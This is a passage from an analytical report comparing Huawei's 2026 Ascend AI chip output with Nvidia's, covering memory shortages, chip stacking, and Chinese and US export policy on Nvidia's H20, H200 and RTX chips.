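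Better networks are part of Tau Scaling, Huawei's effort to save time instead of shrinking transistors. Ren called this Huawei's only way forward. A designer can save time by making each chip faster or by making chips wait less for data. Nvidia does both too, so Tau Scaling guides Huawei's work without giving it an advantage.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's lead to stay at about two to one until 2030, because export controls keep the necessary lithography machines out of China. Until then, Huawei's main ways to raise performance are larger dies, more dies per package and better designs.

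Huawei plans to get around the limit with LogicFolding, which splits a chip's logic between two layers and bonds one on top of the other. The transistors stay the same size, but nearly twice as many fit over the same area, and some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the die. Huawei reports that its 2026 Kirin phone chip has 54% more transistors per unit of area, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher top clock speed. It measured the power saving at a lower clock speed and voltage, so the chip doesn't deliver that saving at its top speed.

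Phone chips are easier to stack than AI chips because they are smaller and give off less heat. If a manufacturer bonds two layers without testing them first, the stack works only if both are free of defects. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing the dies beforehand would avoid some of the waste, but it would not raise the large dies' 12% yield. A phone chip also gives off perhaps 10 watts of heat, compared with hundreds for an AI chip.

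Huawei therefore does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until the 990, in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked logic made on a much denser process. Epoch AI calculates that this would give Feynman nearly four times as many transistors over a given area as Huawei's Ascend chips at that time.

LogicFolding is still a sensible bet for Huawei. China has long experience in chip packaging, the memory manufacturer YMTC already uses the same kind of bonding, and much of the equipment falls outside American controls. But LogicFolding can't improve the Ascend in the years when Ren's argument is weakest.

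### From chips to total output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It built the figure up from the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 950PRs, with the slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs, mostly with HBM that Huawei had stockpiled
- 240,000 950DTs, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs, with smuggled HBM

To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated performance. The 1.07 million 950s count as about half an H100 each, or about 540,000 in total. The 910Cs count as about 0.8 each and add another 340,000, bringing the total to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

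Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, which average nearly four H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million H100-equivalents. It will make four times as many chips as Huawei, and each does between six and seven times as much arithmetic. Huawei's total computing power is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

So clustering does not solve Huawei's problem at the level of the whole company, because Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, not more.

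### Memory and foreign parts

HBM limits production because every current Ascend except the 950PR needs it. The leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and export controls have cut Huawei off from their latest products. CXMT has only begun to make HBM in volume.

Huawei relied on foreign parts in 2025. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI assumes 80% of them went to Huawei. Each 910C needs eight stacks. Huawei also bought processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries, nearly three million by McGuire's estimate.

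Those dies may account for almost everything Huawei sold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs up to March 2026 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). With two dies in each 910C and one in each 910B, that takes about 2.4 million dies, or three million if a fifth of the chips fail during packaging. SMIC may have made some of the dies, but Huawei's sales so far are poor evidence of what China can produce alone.

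Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. This forecast excludes the 950PR, which has no HBM and could use Chinese memory, because Huawei's later chips all appear to need faster memory. Huawei could change those plans if the shortage persists. With the 950PR included, Huawei's 2026 output using only Chinese memory would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's.

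Extra HBM would do less each year to help Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as CXMT expands. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios puts the total computing power Nvidia produces at nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, which would cost more than 40 billion dollars, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

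### How good are the estimates?

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. McGuire's main forecast assumed 400,000 Ascends in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. To be safe, he also worked out a case he considered very generous to Huawei, with twice as many chips. Its figure for 2025, 800,000, was double the highest public estimate and four times the US government's. Epoch AI later arrived at the same figure, and the market research firm IDC counted shipments of 812,000, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026).

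McGuire's conclusion holds despite the mistake. Even in the aggressive case, he expected Huawei to produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is close to his, with fewer Ascends but also fewer Nvidia chips. McGuire was arguing against approving H200 sales to China, so he had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but his case did not depend on low production figures.

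Epoch AI's figures come from a model with some uncertain inputs. Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled HBM using unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and an assumed price per gigabyte, and it calls the result highly speculative. But smuggled HBM supplies only 80,000 of the chips that the model directly assigns to 2026. The total is also consistent with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Even if Epoch AI's estimate were as far off as the US government's was for 2025, Nvidia would still be six times ahead.

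Another check comes from Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count its cooling units and estimate how much power the computers inside can use. From that, they calculated that the buildings already in operation could run about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these would have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

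The check is only partly independent, because Cottier and Bye took the mix of chips from Epoch AI's sales estimates. But the cooling equipment is visible from space, and the buildings would need more of it if they held many more Ascends. Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### What the comparison with Nvidia leaves out

Rated arithmetic speed understates how well the Ascend runs models. The 950DT has half the memory speed of a B300, a much smaller gap than in arithmetic, and decode depends mostly on memory speed. In the analysis of DeepSeek's live service, two Ascends did roughly the work of one B200 at a typical load, although their ratings suggested it would take more than five. If that held for every chip and every task, Huawei's effective total would be about 10% of Nvidia's instead of 4%. It probably doesn't hold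 for training. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, which is below its rating.

Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. IDC counted about 1.65 million AI chips from all Chinese companies in 2025, twice Huawei's shipments, with Alibaba's chip unit T-Head second at 265,000. Many of the other companies' chips are weaker, and Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power to Huawei. Including the other companies would raise the Chinese total to about a quarter above Huawei's. A fair comparison would then also include Google and AMD on the American side. McGuire estimated that Google's chips alone added 34% to Nvidia's total in 2025. The smaller Chinese companies also compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory.

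Huawei admits that it cannot supply the Chinese market, although Xu Zhijun says that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The admission answers the best objection to comparing Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, which is that Ren was talking about what China needs. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that Huawei made the admission at the September conference, weeks before Xu repeated it to reporters. Shilov reported that Huawei had shelved a global launch because Chinese demand exceeded supply.

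Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Huawei will make in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate.

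## Beijing's guidance against Nvidia chips and its self-sufficiency policy

Huawei cannot make enough AI chips for the Chinese market, yet since 2025 Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that would fill part of the gap. Most of this guidance has been looser than a ban, though news reports often call it one.

A ban is a published rule that forbids a purchase and sets a penalty for making it. Chinese regulators more often use informal guidance, in which officials write to a company or call it to a meeting to tell it what they want. Guidance carries no stated penalty, but companies that need licences from the same officials usually comply. Beijing can also drop guidance without repealing anything. A security review examines whether a product is dangerous and can lead to restrictions on certain users, as when China barred Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure.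 A subsidy makes the domestic product cheaper but leaves the foreign one on sale.

Any of these can reduce imports without making a country self-sufficient. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power, Chinese factories can make 40, and the companies import another 40. Domestic chips have half the market. If the government stops the imports, the domestic share rises to 100%, but the factories still meet only 40% of demand.

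### The H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within American export limits. It does far less arithmetic than Nvidia's best chips but has fast memory, which suits inference. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025, lifted the block in July, and then made Nvidia agree to give the government 15% of the revenue.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. AP News' *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator claimed unnamed American experts had said Nvidia could already track its chips and switch them off remotely. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require such tracking, had been before Congress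 since May but had not advanced. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

The summons and the denial are on the record, but accounts of what followed rely mostly on unnamed sources. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. According to the full story, carried by Advisor Perspectives, the notices were not an outright ban. In some, officials asked companies why they bought the H20 instead of a Chinese chip, whether the purchase was necessary, and whether they had found security problems in the H20. MLex's *China presses tech giants to cut back on Nvidia chips* (2025) names the internet regulator and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology among the agencies involved, and ByteDance,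 Alibaba and Tencent among the companies.

Remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have helped to prompt the guidance. In July he said on television that America was not selling China its best chips, or even its third-best. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and issued the guidance partly in response.

In September the internet regulator went further and told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI models, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The Financial Times first reported that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips but later removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips*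 (2025). The regulator never published the order, but it worked much like a ban on the RTX Pro 6000D.

### The wider policy

Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips long before the H20 dispute. Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued in 2015, called for domestic supply of 70% of core components and key materials by 2025. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, puts state money into chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended that the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, include "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other technologies.

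Other official targets cover the use of AI and computing, regardless of who makes the chips. A 2023 plan aimed for more than 300 exaflops of computing capacity by 2025, and both Nvidia and Huawei chips counted towards it. In August 2025 the State Council called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. Officials need more chips to meet goals like these, and imports are the quickest way to get them.

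Beijing also steers demand towards domestic chips. Its energy-efficiency standards for data centres exclude the H20. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The Financial Times reported the same month that several local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. The subsidy offsets the cost of the extra power that clusters of weaker chips use.

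### The H200

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which McGuire calculates has over six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia got licences and orders but delivered nothing for months. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* attributes the delay to contradictory conditions. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

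On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Deccan Chronicle's summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), says that Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland and said they could ship them to Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that Beijing now decides on each import separately.

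Hong Kong may appeal to companies because it satisfies both governments. American export rules treat it as part of China, while mainland customs treats it as outside. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). An H200 has the same rated computing power as an H100, so this stock has about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026.

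### Why Beijing refuses chips its companies want

There are four main explanations for Beijing's conduct. The H200 helps distinguish between them, because it was a much better chip than the one Beijing had discouraged.

| Explanation | What Beijing would do when offered a better Nvidia chip |
|---|---|
| Fear of backdoors | Keep it out of sensitive systems, however good it is |
| Guaranteed demand for Chinese chips | Admit it only for work that Chinese chips do badly |
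| Bargaining for better chips | Accept once the offer is good enough |
| Misjudged domestic supply | Admit more as the shortage becomes obvious |

Security concerns can explain only part of Beijing's guidance against Nvidia chips. China had reason to worry about backdoors, since American officials were exploring location tracking to catch smugglers. The August 2025 notices were also strictest where a backdoor would do most harm, and Beijing had treated Teslas and iPhones similarly. But fear of backdoors doesn't explain why Beijing later told private companies to use their Nvidia chips abroad, where American authorities can reach them more easily. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to prefer Chinese chips for inference. Fear of backdoors doesn't explain that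 distinction either, because a remote off switch would be just as dangerous in a chip used for training.

A broader security concern, the fear of depending on Nvidia, fits Beijing's guidance better. If Washington stopped sales or software support, a company with 10,000 H200s would suffer much less than one that had built its whole business on them. The usual remedy for such dependence is to build up domestic suppliers.

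Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Bloomberg in August 2025 that Beijing seemed to be using uncertainty to create a captive market big enough to absorb Huawei's supply, while still allowing H20 purchases to meet real needs. The reported division between training and inference fits his account. DeepSeek had already split the work on its V4 model this way, training it on Nvidia chips and running it on Huawei's 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

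Huawei already sells everything it can make. Releasing the H200s in Hong Kong would probably not reduce its sales this year, so protecting current revenue can't be Beijing's only motive. Beijing may be thinking further ahead. A company that fills its data centres with H200s has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's CANN, and it would still have to do that work to switch once Huawei can supply more chips. Smaller manufacturers also need customers. Shares in one of them, Cambricon, rose by their daily limit of 20% on the news of the August notices.

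McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better. Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chip would have helped them, so the only other explanation he sees is that Beijing did not understand how little its own factories could make. The timing supports him, since in 2025 Washington offered the H200 within months of the refusal.

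McGuire was writing just as the United States approved the H200, before Beijing's response was known. If Beijing had been holding out for a better chip, it should have accepted the H200. It could still be waiting for Blackwell, but then any refusal would fit the theory that it is holding out, and each month it waits, Chinese companies go without computing power they need now.

Misjudgment could explain why Beijing first approved H200s in 2026, but not why it was still refusing large imports in November 2025. The questions in the August 2025 letters suggest that officials did not know how well Chinese chips could replace the H20, and they may have approved the H200s after learning that Chinese chips could not replace it very well. But they must have known about the shortage by November, because Huawei had said publicly in September and October that it could not meet demand.

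Beijing's wish to guarantee demand for Chinese chips and its fear of depending on foreign ones best explain its guidance against Nvidia. Together they account for both the small number of H200s entering China and the preference for Chinese chips in inference. Bargaining and ignorance may have mattered more in 2025. The agencies involved may also have had different motives. For example, an internet regulator might worry about backdoors, while an industry ministry might worry about Huawei's sales.

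BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported in October that the three companies had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, another workstation card. They want the cards mainly for inference, the work that Beijing would like to reserve for Chinese chips, and Nvidia plans commercial deliveries from early 2027. The case for guaranteed demand will weaken if regulators let the cards in and strengthen if they cancel the orders, as they did with the RTX Pro 6000D.

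### Market shares and unmet demand

Nvidia said in its annual report for the 2026 financial year that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre computing market and was no longer counting on revenue from it. Jensen Huang put Nvidia's share at zero. Analysts at Bernstein had put it at 66% in 2024 and expected it to drop to about 8% in the coming years.

In June, the research firm TrendForce made a less dramatic forecast for China's AI server market, which Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. TrendForce expected the combined share of foreign suppliers to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. The share of Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, would rise from 46% to 56%, and that of chips Chinese internet companies design for themselves from 20% to 23%. The foreign share includes AMD and other companies as well as Nvidia,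 which may explain some of the difference from Huang's zero. Huang may also have chosen the lowest number because he wants looser export controls.

On TrendForce's figures, Chinese designs would take nearly 80% of the market, but that share counts only what companies manage to buy. Orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 give some idea of what they would buy if they could. Chinese customers have asked for more than six million cards, while one source told Reuters that Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia told partners to expect perhaps 5–10% of what they had requested. Buyers who expect a fraction of their order have good reason to ask for too much, so the six million figure probably exaggerates real demand. However, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) notes that a company listed in Shenzhen disclosed an order for 20,000 cards.

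A year earlier Chinese companies had shown little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, which performs about as well. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that the companies were hoping Washington would allow a more powerful chip, while 권 says they found the 6000D too expensive for what it did. So the regulators' September 2025 instruction may have done them little harm at the time. Nvidia has since discontinued the chip, and its price in China has reportedly doubled.

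Prices for better chips have risen even more. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before, according to one of Reuters' sources. A server with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

### Nvidia chips abroad

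Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. McGuire noted in December 2025 that American rules stopped them from owning the most advanced chips but let them rent them through cloud services. The New York Times has reported, for example, that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Renting abroad also suited Beijing, because it let companies use Nvidia chips for their hardest work and left the mainland market to Chinese suppliers.

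The United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from getting around the export controls through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

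The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, as do about 220 of Nvidia's B300s, or three full racks. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid the rule by dividing chips among them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though customers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

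The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rule as part of a wider clampdown on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A company that kept some access under a licence would lose less time.

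Its rival Z.AI is already late with GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of the sources blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The same person said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter of that size. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.
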